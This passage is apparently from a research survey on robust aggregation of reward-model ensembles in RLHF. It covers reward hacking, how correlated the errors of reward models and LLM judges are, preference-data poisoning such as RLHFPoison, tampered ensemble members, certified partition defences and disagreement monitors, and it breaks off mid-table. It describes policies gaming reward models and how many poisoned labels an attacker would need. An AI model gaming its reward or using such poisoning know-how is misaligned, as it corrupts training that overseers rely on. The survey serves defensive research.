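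The 95% interval for the advantage of the three leading rules runs from −1.7 to +4.2 percentage points, so the result does not show that the rules are equivalent. An improvement of four points would be large at a base rate of 10%, and the test could easily have missed it.

Using an ensemble at all had a clearer effect. Five-member ensembles selected correct solutions 2.8 points more often than single members did on average, with an interval from 0.3 to 5.8. They also cut score inflation, the amount by which the reward of the selected solution overstates its quality, by 0.107 points. Among the rules, only the weighted mean inflated scores no more than the plain mean did, while the minimum and the disagreement penalty both inflated them more. The measure uses centred scores, so lowering every score equally does not reduce the measured inflation.

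These comparisons are hard to generalize because the generator was weak. It solved only about 3% of the problems per attempt, and only 41% of the problems had any correct solution among the 32 candidates. On the test set the figure was 37%, or 44 problems, and even the leading rules failed to select a correct solution on 31 of those. A stronger generator would produce many good candidates, so the task would change from finding a rare correct answer to avoiding a rare bad one, which is closer to how reward hacking is usually described. The study also covers only one task and a modest search, and it didn't include training a policy on the rewards.

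In an earlier set of runs with two small generators, Afrin and Shihab used a separate learned model as the evaluator and averaged up to four members. Going from one member to four reduced score inflation by 33% for one generator and 46% for the other, but the quality lost by missing the best candidate fell by only 10% and 16%, respectively. A fall in inflation alone is therefore weak evidence that a rule has improved the output.

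### Larger reward models and language-model judges

Later experiments used larger models but rarely compared robust rules. A limited search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found none that tested a median, trimmed mean or Huber estimate across reward models while a policy optimised the result. The search may have missed better tests.

Most later work uses ensembles as a baseline for another method. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) applies Coste and colleagues' three rules to five reward models, with variance penalties of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) uses an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and its baselines include ensembles and a multi-headed model like the one Yan and colleagues used. Because later researchers took their rules from a study that did not include the median, they had little chance to see whether it would have done better.

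Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, repeated the usual synthetic design at a larger scale, with 8-billion-parameter reward models and a 70-billion-parameter reference evaluator. They trained policies on the mean of an ensemble and on the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation, choosing the multiple from 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0. Their method, which finds responses that fool a reward model and adds them to its training data as bad examples, matched or beat both ensemble rules. Most of its benefit was greater stability in long training runs, and it only slightly improved the best quality reached during training.

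Bukharin and colleagues also measured how disagreement between two reward models relates to quality, which may help explain why the rules so often tie. The correlation between disagreement and the reference score was only −0.05 on responses from the starting policy, but −0.70 on responses from a policy trained to exploit one of the two models. They conclude that penalising disagreement throughout training may mostly add noise, because disagreement is a poor indicator of quality until the responses become unusual.

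The second correlation is partly built into the experiment. The exploiting policy was trained to find responses that one model scores high and the other scores very low. The models therefore disagree strongly on these responses, which will also be poor if the second model is any good. Ordinary training doesn't reward low scores from another member, and the policy may drift towards responses on which the members agree. The −0.70 correlation shows that disagreement can expose an error that one member makes alone, but it probably overstates the relation in ordinary training.

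Among experiments that use language models as judges, *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* tested only the average. The panel's reward rose more smoothly than a single judge's, but the reward hacking described earlier still occurred. Three of the four judges were frozen, and the fourth was the model in training, so errors in the reward could have come from mistakes the frozen judges shared, from changes in the fourth judge, or from both. A robust rule might limit the effect of changes in the fourth judge but not of shared mistakes, so a comparison with the median would have helped to separate the two.

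*Multi-Reward Hacking* (October 2026), a theoretical paper, studies symmetric rules, which treat all their inputs alike, in a toy problem with a harder-to-earn primary reward and an easier auxiliary one. Under a symmetric rule, training reinforces the easier behaviour faster, and the policy eventually abandons the harder one. True quality rises and then falls if it depends mostly on the primary reward. The proof requires the rule to give a higher score for earning one reward than for earning neither, which is true of an average but not of a minimum. However, the two rewards measure different things, so the result applies only loosely to ensemble members that are all meant to score the same quality.

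### The rule matters less than the members

In the best-of-n results of Eisenstein and colleagues, the choice of members affected the evaluator's score more, on average, than the choice of rule. Using the mean instead of the median raised the score by an average of 0.03 points over the 12 comparisons. Keeping the mean but using members from different pretraining runs, instead of members that shared one, raised it by an average of 0.10 points over the six combinations of task and size. In all six, the median of members with different pretraining beat the mean of members with shared pretraining.

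Reinforcement learning magnified this difference for weak reward models. On dialogue, with the smallest members and a penalty weight of 0.025, changing the members raised the mean's score from 0.04 to 1.22 and the median's from 0.15 to 1.17. With the same members, the two rules differed by at most 0.11, so the choice of rule mattered much less than the choice of members.

Using members with different pretraining did not always help. For the largest members on summaries, the mean scored 2.36 with shared pretraining and 2.37 with different pretraining at the weakest penalty. At a penalty weight of 0.03, shared pretraining was slightly ahead, at 2.09 against 2.00. Separate pretraining runs are also expensive, while changing the rule is free. An engineer who can't replace the members may only be able to change the rule, and the results with noisy labels suggest trying a mild penalty on disagreement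 alongside a small KL penalty. Hahami and colleagues reach a similar recommendation from theory.

In the same data, the median improved on a single model by less than the mean did. With different pretraining, the average improvement in best-of-n was 0.16 points for the mean and 0.12 for the median, so the median kept about three-quarters of the benefit. With shared pretraining, it kept just over half. A developer who chose the median to protect against a badly wrong member would give up the rest in ordinary use.

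### No experiment plants a faulty member

Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much quality the median preserves when a member is corrupted, which none of these comparisons measures. In the runs by Coste and colleagues, the wrong labels affected all five members alike. Eisenstein and colleagues trained all their members on the same preference data with the same recipe, and the term that fixed the prompt constants also discouraged extreme scores on the training pairs. These conditions make it unlikely that one member's scores would be far from the others'.

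Afrin and Shihab used reward models that differed more, but all were unaltered. Their best-single-model rule lets one member decide everything, so it doesn't show what happens when one bad member is combined with four sound ones.

Bukharin and colleagues came closest to producing the missing case. For each of 128 prompts in their synthetic test, their method found a response that the targeted reward model scored above average and the reference evaluator scored nearly two standard deviations below average. They used these responses to retrain the reward model. A researcher could instead add the targeted model to four others and optimise a policy against the ensemble's mean and then its median. Even that experiment would test a weakness found by search, not a member poisoned beforehand.

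A direct test would keep four members fixed, replace the fifth with a tampered copy, and train separate policies on the mean, the median and the minimum. It would then repeat the runs with a second tampered member. The range guarantee limits how far one corrupted score can move the median on any response, but measuring how much quality a policy loses within that limit would require training one.

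## How independent are the errors of different reward models?

Reward models share many of their errors, so an ensemble is usually equivalent to a much smaller number of independent models. In two studies from 2026, a set of four reward models was equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, and a panel of nine language-model judges to about 2 to 2.5. Supporters of outvoting and those who distrust consensus disagree most about how independent the errors are, because a vote removes an error on a response only if most members don't make the same error.

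### What five or fifty members are worth

An ensemble of J reward models with average error correlation ρ has an effective number of members equal to J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ). With ρ = 0.4, this is 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.4) = 1.92 for five members and 50 / (1 + 49 × 0.4) = 2.43 for fifty, close to the limit of 2.5. Adding 45 members therefore raises the effective number by about 0.5 but takes ten times the compute. Halving the correlation to 0.2 helps more, raising the effective number for five members to 2.78.

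These figures are for the mean. If the errors are normally distributed, the median of five members with ρ = 0.4 is about as accurate as the mean of 1.75 independent members.

### How differently reward models choose

Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models that were almost equally accurate on ordinary text, then let each one pick the best of 64 summaries. The table shows how often two models picked the same summary. Two models choosing at random would agree 1.6% of the time.

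| Size of reward model | Different pretraining runs | Same pretraining run |
|---|---|---|
| 220 million parameters | 30% | 59% |
| 770 million parameters | 26% | 55% |
| 3 billion parameters | 26% | 43% |

At every size, models that shared a pretraining run agreed more often than models that didn't, although the gap narrowed as the models grew. The pattern was the same on the dialogue task, where the largest models, choosing among 32 responses, agreed 47% of the time within a run and 35% across runs.

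When reward models choose different summaries, little harm is done if several summaries are equally good, so the models' scores are more informative than their choices. In the best-of-64 test described earlier, the gain in score under models from different pretraining runs was 76% of the gain under the model that made the selection. Under other models from the same pretraining run as the selecting model, it was 89%.

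If scores are normally distributed and equally variable, these percentages are also the correlations between two models' scores for responses to the same prompt. About 24% of the variance in a score would be specific to one member when the members' pretraining differs, and 11% when it is the same. Voting can reduce only this member-specific variance. The remaining 76% or 89% combines true quality with shared error, which can't be distinguished using the members' scores alone.

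Selecting from more candidates exposed more of the error specific to the selecting reward model. The gap between its score and the score from models with different pretraining grew from 0.15 points with two candidates to 0.53 with 64.

### Habits that every member rewarded

Eisenstein and colleagues used two kinds of ensemble. The habits described earlier, such as frequent lists, longer summaries and factual summaries with fewer numbers, came from the more diverse kind, whose members had different pretraining.

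Some of these habits exaggerated slight preferences among the annotators, such as those for length and copying, but the use of lists did not. The researchers found the habits by inspection and did not ask people to rate the results. A list can be a good answer, so the spread of lists doesn't show how many answers became worse.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensemble members make the same mistakes far from their training data. An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose five members have learned from the same annotators' preferences to add 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12 points, respectively, for every ten extra words. When two responses differ by ten words, the effect is too small to matter. But if a policy adds 200 words of padding to a response that all five members scored equally, their scores rise by 1.6 to 2.4 points. The mean and median rise by 2.0 points and the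 minimum by 1.6. Subtracting half the variance from the mean lowers it by only 0.04 points.

The members in this example disagree more about the padded response, but their shared error grows much faster than their disagreement. New pretraining seeds might change the five weights slightly, but the weights would probably all stay positive because the preference for length comes from the annotators. A measure of distance from the training data, such as the prediction error that Yu and colleagues subtract, could increase because the length is unusual.

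Eisenstein and colleagues did not test this explanation directly. Their factuality results are consistent with it, because ensembles helped only a little on that task and varying the pretraining made almost no difference. They suspect that all the models rewarded the same simple strategy of writing very short summaries.

### Nine judges and four reward models

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the effective number of votes for nine language-model judges from seven developers. The main task was natural language inference, in which a judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. A judge's answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority label of 100 human annotators.

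The average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes, and five of them were equivalent to 1.96 on average. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items (5.1%), whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. On 29 of those items they chose the same wrong label, so 9.1% of unanimous votes were wrong. The majority vote was correct on 72.0% of items, almost the same as the best single judge at 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%.

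Some of these errors reflect ambiguous sentences. On the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the effective number of votes rose to 2.67, still far below nine. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes on the three inference datasets. That comparison favours people, though, because the human majority also defines the correct answer.

The result also held on RewardBench, a test in which a judge picks the better of two responses, as a reward model does. The nine judges were worth 1.99 independent votes, and the panel was right 92.7% of the time, compared with 95.5% for the best single judge.

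Afrin and Shihab tested an ensemble of four actual reward models: two DeBERTa models, one model based on Gemma-2B and one based on Mistral-7B. The ensemble scored responses from two small generators. Its effective number of members was 1.56 for one generator and 1.49 for the other.

Evaluator noise may partly explain this low figure, because it looks like an error that all the members share. If noise made up 30% of the measured error variance, the true effective number would be about 2.0, and at 50% it would be about 3.2. Noise on this scale is plausible. Afrin and Shihab found that scores from two evaluators from different model families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on grade-school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

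### From fixed test items to optimised responses

Kohli used fixed test items, and Afrin and Shihab estimated the correlations from ordinary samples, so these numbers don't cover responses selected to fool the members. Optimisation could raise or lower the effective number.

The effective number of independent reward models would be higher if search mainly found errors specific to one member, as it did when Eisenstein and colleagues optimised against a single model. Afrin and Shihab's results also suggest this. An effective number of about 1.5 implies that the spread of the mean error falls by 18% to 20%, but going from one member to four reduced score inflation by 33% and 46%. The comparison is imperfect because the single model was always the same DeBERTa model, which may have been noisier than the others.

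The members' errors would be less independent if the policy reached responses that every member overrated, such as padded summaries. None of these studies measured error correlations while a policy optimised an ensemble's median or mean, so nobody knows which effect is larger.

A low effective number of independent reward models on a fixed test is therefore a reason to doubt that outvoting will help much. Even a high number would not by itself justify trusting the vote under optimisation, because the test may not include the faults that a policy would learn to exploit.

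### Does choosing models from different developers help?

Judges from different developers can still make the same errors. In Kohli's panel, pairs from the same developer had an error correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for other pairs. The three most correlated pairs were all from different developers, with Claude and Gemini the highest at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each developer lowered the effective number of judges from 2.18 to 1.93. Only about a third of this drop came from having seven judges instead of nine. The rest came from the best judges' tendency to fail on the same hard items.

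*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same tendency in a much larger sample, comparing multiple-choice answers from 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models on the smaller leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On the larger leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Part of this agreement may reflect the questions rather than similarity between the models, because some wrong options are more tempting than others.

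On the smaller leaderboard, sharing a developer added about 2 percentage points to this agreement, and having both models one standard deviation more accurate than average added about 13.5. On the larger leaderboard, higher accuracy added 5 points, a shared developer 7, and a shared architecture 8.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Its similarity measure corrects for chance agreement, which is common between accurate models. For example, two independent models that are each 90% accurate are both right or both wrong on 82% of questions.

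An ensemble of stronger models can be more accurate even if its members' errors are more correlated. Suppose better members reduce the individual error variance from 1 to 0.6 but raise the correlation from 0.4 to 0.6. In an ensemble of five, the effective number of independent members falls from 1.9 to 1.5, but the error variance of the mean also falls, from 0.52 to 0.41. Averaging reduces the error less than it did with the weaker members, but the stronger members more than make up the difference.

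Reward models may also share errors with the policy they score. Goel and colleagues asked nine language models to judge free-text answers from 39 models, and every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% versus 41%). If reward models behave like these judges, an ensemble built from the policy's own model family could overrate the policy's mistakes from the start of training.

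### Why pairwise correlations are not enough

Knowing the correlation between every pair of ensemble members isn't enough to work out how often they all fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) presents this as a special case of a classical result that holds for any three or more members.

The ensembles below are hypothetical and have three members each. Each row covers a different 1% of responses, and every member is right on the other 96%.

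| Share of responses | Members wrong in ensemble 1 | Members wrong in ensemble 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | A and B | A, B and C |
| 1% | A and C | A only |
| 1% | B and C | B only |
| 1% | none | C only |

Two ensembles can have the same pairwise error correlations but benefit from different aggregation rules. Suppose each has three members, and every member is wrong on 2% of responses. In the first ensemble, each pair is wrong together on a different 1% of responses, and all three are never wrong at once. In the second, all three are wrong together on 1% of responses, and each is wrong alone on another 1%. Every pair in both ensembles is therefore wrong together on 1% of responses, which gives a correlation of 0.49 and an effective number of 1.5 independent members. If a wrong member always overrates the response, the median overrates 3% of responses in the first ensemble, which is worse than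 a single member, and 1% in the second. The minimum overrates none in the first and 1% in the second. The choice between median and minimum would matter greatly in the first ensemble and much less in the second.

Chen measured how often 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same problem. This happened on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2%), though with so few failures the true rate could be anywhere from 3.0% to 8.1%. A statistical model that assumed normally distributed hidden factors and matched the correlations between pairs predicted only 2.3%. A related statistical model that used only the average correlation was accurate for two models but increasingly underestimated joint failure as more were added, so the underestimate is probably smaller for an ensemble of five.

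Multiple-choice tests can hide joint failures because some models guess correctly. Chen tested this on 79 graduate-level science questions. For each question, at least one model chose the correct option, but when the models had to write their own answers, all of them failed on 10 questions. Correct guesses could also hide joint failures among judges that choose between two or three labels, although Chen didn't study models that score responses.

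A developer can instead count joint failures on responses with trusted labels, but this takes many labels when failures are rare. In another of Chen's tests, at least one model got each of the 130 questions right, yet the true rate of joint failure could still be as high as 3%. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would require about 3,700 labelled responses with no joint failures. Even a 0.1% rate matters because a search over 1,000 candidates would turn up one joint failure on average. The labelled responses should also come from a policy optimised against the ensemble, since the joint failures that matter may not occur in ordinary text.

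### What makes members fail differently, and what it costs

Changing the fine-tuning seed takes the least compute to add an ensemble member, but it also gives the least diversity. Changing the pretraining seed gives more diversity but requires a full pretraining run for each member. Eisenstein and colleagues released their 15 pretrained models, but the largest has only 3 billion parameters. For larger reward models, a developer would more realistically start from existing models made by different companies.

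Mixed models also have drawbacks. Their scores may not share a scale, and a developer who didn't train them can't add the training term that fixes the prompt constants. They may also differ in quality. In Chen's tests of 455 groups of three models, the weaker models outvoted the best one often enough that a majority vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the best model on a hard benchmark and 2 points less accurate on an easier one.

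When Chen matched the models for accuracy, combining three different models beat combining three samples from the single best model by 2.7 points on average. The different models' errors had a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.80 for repeated samples from one model. On competition mathematics the advantage was 2.0 points, which could have been due to chance.

The variance formula shows how much individual accuracy is worth giving up for lower correlation. If five members each have unit error variance, the error variance of their mean is 0.76 when their errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.7, and 0.44 when the correlation is 0.3. The less correlated members could therefore each have an error variance 1.7 times as large and produce an equally accurate mean.

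Training reward models on different preference data might reduce their shared errors more directly than pretraining them differently, but none of these studies isolates the effect of preference data. Eisenstein and colleagues cite an experiment in which Bai and colleagues (2022) trained two reward models on separate parts of a preference dataset and used one to train a policy. The two models' scores diverged as the policy moved away from its starting point, so the models made some different errors even though they shared pretraining data.

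Splitting a dataset leaves each member with fewer comparisons, but the effect may be modest. If the peak gain from optimisation is proportional to the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, in line with the results of Aouad and colleagues, cutting 300,000 comparisons to 60,000 per member would reduce that gain by about 7%. Splitting would not remove a bias that all the annotators share, such as a preference for longer responses. A developer would need different annotators, or different instructions for them, to remove it.

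Training reward models on different objectives could even make their errors run in opposite directions. Eisenstein and colleagues found that rewarding overall summary quality made summaries longer, while rewarding factual accuracy made them shorter. These were separate tasks with different data, so the result doesn't show that an ensemble combining both kinds of reward model would produce summaries of the right length. The two kinds would also measure different things. The median of three quality scores and two factuality scores could be high even if both factuality scores were low, and disagreement between members might mean only that a summary was well written but inaccurate.

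Giving different rubrics to members that judge the same quality might avoid this problem, but the effect is also unknown. Kohli found that rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or making the judges' outputs more random left the effective number between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Kohli applied each change to all nine judges at once, so the experiment didn't test whether giving each judge a different rubric would make their errors less alike.

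## When the corruption is deliberate: poisoned data and tampered members

The median protects an ensemble against deliberate corruption if the attacker can influence fewer than half the members. This condition holds when someone tampers with one member out of five. It usually fails when someone poisons the preference data, because the members usually learn from the same comparisons. Training each member on separate data restores the condition, but in the worst case a five-member ensemble then withstands only two poisoned comparisons.

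### Tampered members and poisoned datasets

Suppose a developer trains four reward models and downloads a fifth from an outside supplier, and someone has altered the fifth model's weights. The range guarantee still limits how far that model can move the median. The 8.0 that one member gave Response B could come from such tampering. Taking the minimum would also exclude the 8.0, but the same member could then cause good answers to be rejected by scoring them low.

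If all five members train on the same poisoned preference comparisons, they can all learn the same fault. The share of bad members then exceeds the breakdown point before any scores are combined, and the scores look like those of response D, which every member overrates. Retraining with new random seeds won't help, because the fault is in the data.

Changing a small share of preference labels can be enough to bias a reward model. In *RLHFPoison* (2023), Wang, Wu and colleagues changed 5% of the labels in a harmlessness preference dataset to favour responses with a particular property. The reward model trained on it preferred those responses in 50% of test pairs, up from 42%. Its accuracy at telling safer responses from harmful ones fell only from 69.9% to 69.0%, so an ordinary accuracy test would probably not have exposed the change. *SAFER* (2025) cites attacks that changed as little as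 0.3% of the labels, and the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) cites a study in which larger models were no more resistant to poisoning than smaller ones.

How much poisoned data an attacker needs depends on what the attacker can do. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis in which attackers who can only add comparisons to a dataset may have to add a large number to mislead training.

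### Giving each member its own data

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) introduced a defence for classifiers against poisoned training data. A hash function turns each training example into a number, which determines which of k groups the example joins. One classifier trains on each group, and the classifiers vote on the answer, so a poisoned example can change only one vote. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that this also covers backdoors, faults that appear only when the input contains a trigger, as long as the attacker can plant them only by poisoning training data.

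*Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) extended the defence to models that output a number by replacing the vote with the median. The result therefore applies to reward models if their training is deterministic (the same data always produce the same model).

The number of poisoned comparisons that the median withstands follows from a short count. Let k be odd, and let ξ be a level that the reward of some bad response should not exceed. Suppose L members score the response at or below ξ. The median stays at or below ξ as long as at least (k + 1)/2 members do. In the worst case, each poisoned comparison lifts one of the L members above ξ, so the median is safe against

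R = L − (k + 1)/2

poisoned comparisons.

If all five members score the response correctly, R is 2, and an attacker needs three poisoned comparisons in three different groups to control the median. For response B, with ξ set to the good answer's score of 1.00, R is 1 because the fifth member already overrates B. If two honest members overrate a response, R is 0. Best-of-n tends to select such responses, so an attacker benefits from the honest members' mistakes.

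Two poisoned comparisons can still corrupt at most two of the five members, however, so the range guarantee holds for every response.

How the developer splits the data also matters. If the hash that assigns comparisons to groups depends on the label, changing one label may move that comparison to a different group. The change could then affect two members, because one loses an example and the other gains one. Assigning comparisons by prompt alone avoids this.

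A dishonest annotator is a bigger problem, because one person may label thousands of comparisons, and a random split would spread them across every member. If the developer instead gives all of each annotator's comparisons to a single member, a dishonest annotator can corrupt only that member, and R is then measured in dishonest annotators rather than comparisons. But members would then differ because their annotators have different tastes, and the median could discard a legitimate minority view.

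### What smaller training sets cost

Coste and colleagues trained all five members on the full dataset. If they had split the data, each member would have had a fifth of it. The table estimates how much splitting the data would weaken each member in larger ensembles. Like the earlier estimate, it uses Aouad and colleagues' curve and a dataset of 300,000 comparisons. The third column assumes that every member would score the response correctly without the poisoned data.

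| Members | Comparisons per member | Poisoned comparisons withstood | Share of the dataset | Loss of peak gain for a single member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60,000 | 2 | 0.0007% | 7% |
| 21 | 14,286 | 10 | 0.003% | 13% |
| 101 | 2,970 | 50 | 0.02% | 20% |
| 1,001 | 300 | 500 | 0.17% | 33% |

The last two rows extrapolate the curve to very small datasets, where it may not hold. With five members, both the loss and the protection are modest. Even 1,001 members, all of which would have to score every response, would withstand a smaller share of poisoned data than the 0.3% used in the attacks that *SAFER* cites.

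Splitting the data more cleverly may not help much. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) builds larger, overlapping training sets, so each example reaches several members. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that overlapping sets generally need several times as many members to give a better guarantee than separate ones. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true and each member learns as efficiently from its data as any method could, partitioning is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence. Reward models that learn well from a few hundred comparisons would therefore make the defence more practical.

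### When splitting the data makes an attack easier

The worst-case count assumes that a single poisoned comparison can ruin a member, which is very pessimistic for a network trained on 60,000 comparisons. Hammoudeh and Lowd also derive a guarantee for members that take several poisoned examples to corrupt. If each member takes r examples, an attacker needs r(k + 1)/2 to control the median of k members that would otherwise all score the response correctly. On their test datasets, none of which involved reward models, they could guarantee up to half of predictions with 1% of the training data corrupted, and up to 30% with 4% corrupted. To use the stronger guarantee, a developer must prove a value of r for each member, which is difficult for a large neural network.

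Whether splitting the data among five members helps depends on how r, the number of poisoned comparisons needed to corrupt one reward model, changes with the size of that model's training set. If r is 50 at any size, an attacker needs 50 poisoned comparisons when the members share the data, but 150 to corrupt a majority of three when they don't. If r is instead 5% of a model's training data, the attacker must poison 5% of the dataset when it is shared but only 3% when it is split (5% of three-fifths), so splitting makes the attack easier. In general, splitting the data five ways helps only if r grows more slowly than N^0.68, where N is the number of comparisons and 0.68 is log 3/log 5.

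The 3% figure assumes that the attacker knows which comparisons go to which member. If the developer keeps the assignment secret, the poisoned comparisons spread roughly evenly across members and the attacker again needs about 5% of the whole dataset, so splitting neither helps nor hurts. Splitting is therefore most useful against attacks that need only a few examples.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) applied the approach to preference data, but with policies instead of reward models. It split HH-RLHF, a public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness preferences, into 20 parts, trained a language model on each, and had the models vote on every token. Against the smallest amount of poisoning tested, one of its methods guaranteed only 20 to 26 tokens. A reward ensemble would have an easier task because each member scores the whole response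 once.

The guarantee is also harder to maintain when a developer keeps collecting feedback, because an attacker who supplies a steady share of the new comparisons will soon exceed an allowance of two. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) instead bound the long-run damage from an attacker who poisons a fixed share of incoming data and adapts to the model at every step. They computed the bound for a reward model that is a linear function of features from the language model BERT, and left deep reward models to future work.

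### Removing suspicious labels before training

A developer can also try to clean the preference data, which would protect every member even if they all share one dataset. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal et al., 2025) does this with trimmed maximum likelihood. Suppose an attacker has corrupted at most a share ε of N comparisons. The method fits a reward model, calculates how probable each label is under that model, keeps the (1 − ε)N most probable labels and fits the model again. It repeats these steps until the fit improves by less than a set amount. A label that prefers a response scored three points lower has a probability of about 5%, so it is among the first to be dropped.

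In *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026) assume that the true reward is a linear function of known features, that honest labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, and that the comparisons vary in every direction of the feature space. Under these assumptions, the method is guaranteed to estimate the reward with an error of order ε^(1−o(1)), or nearly proportional to ε, even if the attacker sees the whole dataset before choosing what to change.

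If the data cover only the responses that a good policy would produce, the best known guarantees for the policy's performance are of order √ε rather than ε. For ε = 0.05, ignoring constants, that is 0.22 instead of 0.05.

Nika and colleagues know of no comparable estimator for models beyond generalised linear models, so a reward model whose whole network changes in training has no such guarantee. A linear layer trained on top of a frozen network comes closer to meeting the assumptions because its features are fixed. Trimming also requires an estimate of ε. If the estimate is too low, some poisoned data remains, and if it is too high, trimming removes honest labels, starting with unusual preferences. In either case, trimming may miss wrong labels on close comparisons, because honest annotators often disagree about those too.

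Other methods relax the need for a fixed ε or use different evidence. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* treats corrupted labels as rare outliers and estimates them together with the reward, using a penalty to keep their number small. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* estimates how reliable each annotator is. In *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025), two reward models filter each other's training data, which raised RewardBench scores by up to 9.94 points when 40% of the labels were noisy. These methods mainly address honest mistakes and inconsistency, and good results don't guarantee protection against an attacker who chooses which labels to change.

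### Averaging weights instead of scores

*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) argues that averaging the scores of several reward models doesn't make them more robust to inconsistent labels. It averages the models' weights instead, which produces a single reward model that takes no more compute to run than one member. The members must start from the same pretrained model, because averaging the weights of unrelated networks doesn't produce a working network.

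To test the argument, they swapped 25% of the labels in a summarisation dataset and trained two reward models on the result. The weight average fitted the swapped labels less closely than the score average did, and it was more accurate on summaries from new sources, though by less than one percentage point.

Ramé and colleagues explain the result with a simplified model in which each training run learns a given feature with probability p. When many models are combined, averaging their scores scales the feature's influence by p, while averaging their weights scales it by p². A feature that helps to memorise wrong labels and appears in 20% of runs therefore keeps 20% of its influence under score averaging, but only 4% under weight averaging.

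The median would also suppress such a quirk unless most runs learned it. If five runs each learn it independently with probability 0.2, at least three do so only 5.8% of the time. The argument is therefore a reason to avoid the mean, not ensembles that use the median.

Ramé and colleagues also trained policies on rewards learned from data with 25% wrong labels. When judged with a larger reward model, the policy trained on the average of two models' scores began reward hacking early and did worse than the policy trained on the weight average. The median of two scores is the same as their mean, so this comparison can't show what a robust rule would have done. A pair is also a weak ensemble. In Coste and colleagues' best-of-n runs, also with 25% wrong labels, the mean of five members beat a single model, so averaging scores can give some protection against wrong labels.

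Random label swaps also don't simulate an attack well. They have no common pattern, so each run memorises them in its own way. An attacker who wants a particular behaviour has to teach a consistent pattern, which every run may learn. If they all do, p is close to 1 in the simplified model, and squaring it changes almost nothing. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for honest data, where the weight average will probably rely on the length of a summary if every member does.

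Weight averaging also doesn't protect against a tampered member, whose altered weights shift the average just as an extreme score shifts a mean. Training the members on separate data before averaging their weights could be more promising. If only one of five members sees the poisoned comparisons, the pattern has a p of 0.2, and in the simplified model its influence falls to 4%. Ramé and colleagues propose training members on data from different groups of labellers, but didn't test this.

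### Lessons from distributed learning

Research on distributed learning, in which many machines send model updates to a server, shows that robust rules limit the harm from malicious participants but don't remove it. Researchers call a participant Byzantine if it may send anything. As *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) summarises, the server can take the median or trimmed mean of each parameter, or use Krum, which selects an update that lies close to its neighbours. These rules stop extreme updates, but they can miss malicious updates that fall within the range of honest ones. In *FedRAD* (2021), malicious participants trained their models on wrong labels. When the honest participants' data also differed from one another, the malicious models looked much like the honest ones, and several rules that compare model parameters failed. *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise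 reports successful attacks on several robust rules, including the geometric median, which extends the median to many dimensions.

The parallel overstates the risk to reward ensembles in two respects. An attacker can make a small change to each of an update's many parameters, whereas a reward is a single number that the range guarantee limits directly. *FedRAD* got better results by taking the median of the models' predictions, which is closer to what a reward ensemble does. A developer can also retest or replace a suspicious reward model, while the server in distributed learning usually can't see the participants' training data, as *Rethinking Byzantine Robustness in Federated Recommendation from Sparse Aggregation Perspective* (2025) points out.

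The parallel is too optimistic in other respects. The theory usually assumes that honest participants are noisy sources of the same correct update, so their combined error shrinks as more of them join, and that the number of malicious participants has a fixed limit. Neither assumption is safe for reward models under optimisation, because the models share errors and their majorities shift.

An outlying score may also come from an untampered member that has learned something the others haven't. *When Latent Agents Lie* raises this problem for language-model agents that each see different evidence, and the problem applies equally to reward models trained on separate data. If only one comparison in the dataset penalises a rare fault, only one of the five members can learn from it, and the median will discard that member's low score. Training members on separate data therefore limits the influence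 of valuable comparisons as well as poisoned ones.

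## Can disagreement be kept as a warning while the score stays robust?

A developer can use the median score as the reward and still record how much the members disagree, which partly answers the objection that robust rules hide errors. Three of five members overrate response C, a bad answer. The other two members' low scores wouldn't change the reward, but they could trigger a human review, a new label or a stop to training. The record helps only with errors that some members avoid, so it wouldn't expose response D, which all five overrate. Disagreement has also proved a weak guide to error on ordinary text.

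### What a monitor would flag

Suppose a monitor flags any response whose five scores have a standard deviation above 0.5. The table applies this threshold to the invented responses.

| Response | Median | Standard deviation | Lowest score minus median | Highest score minus median | Flag |
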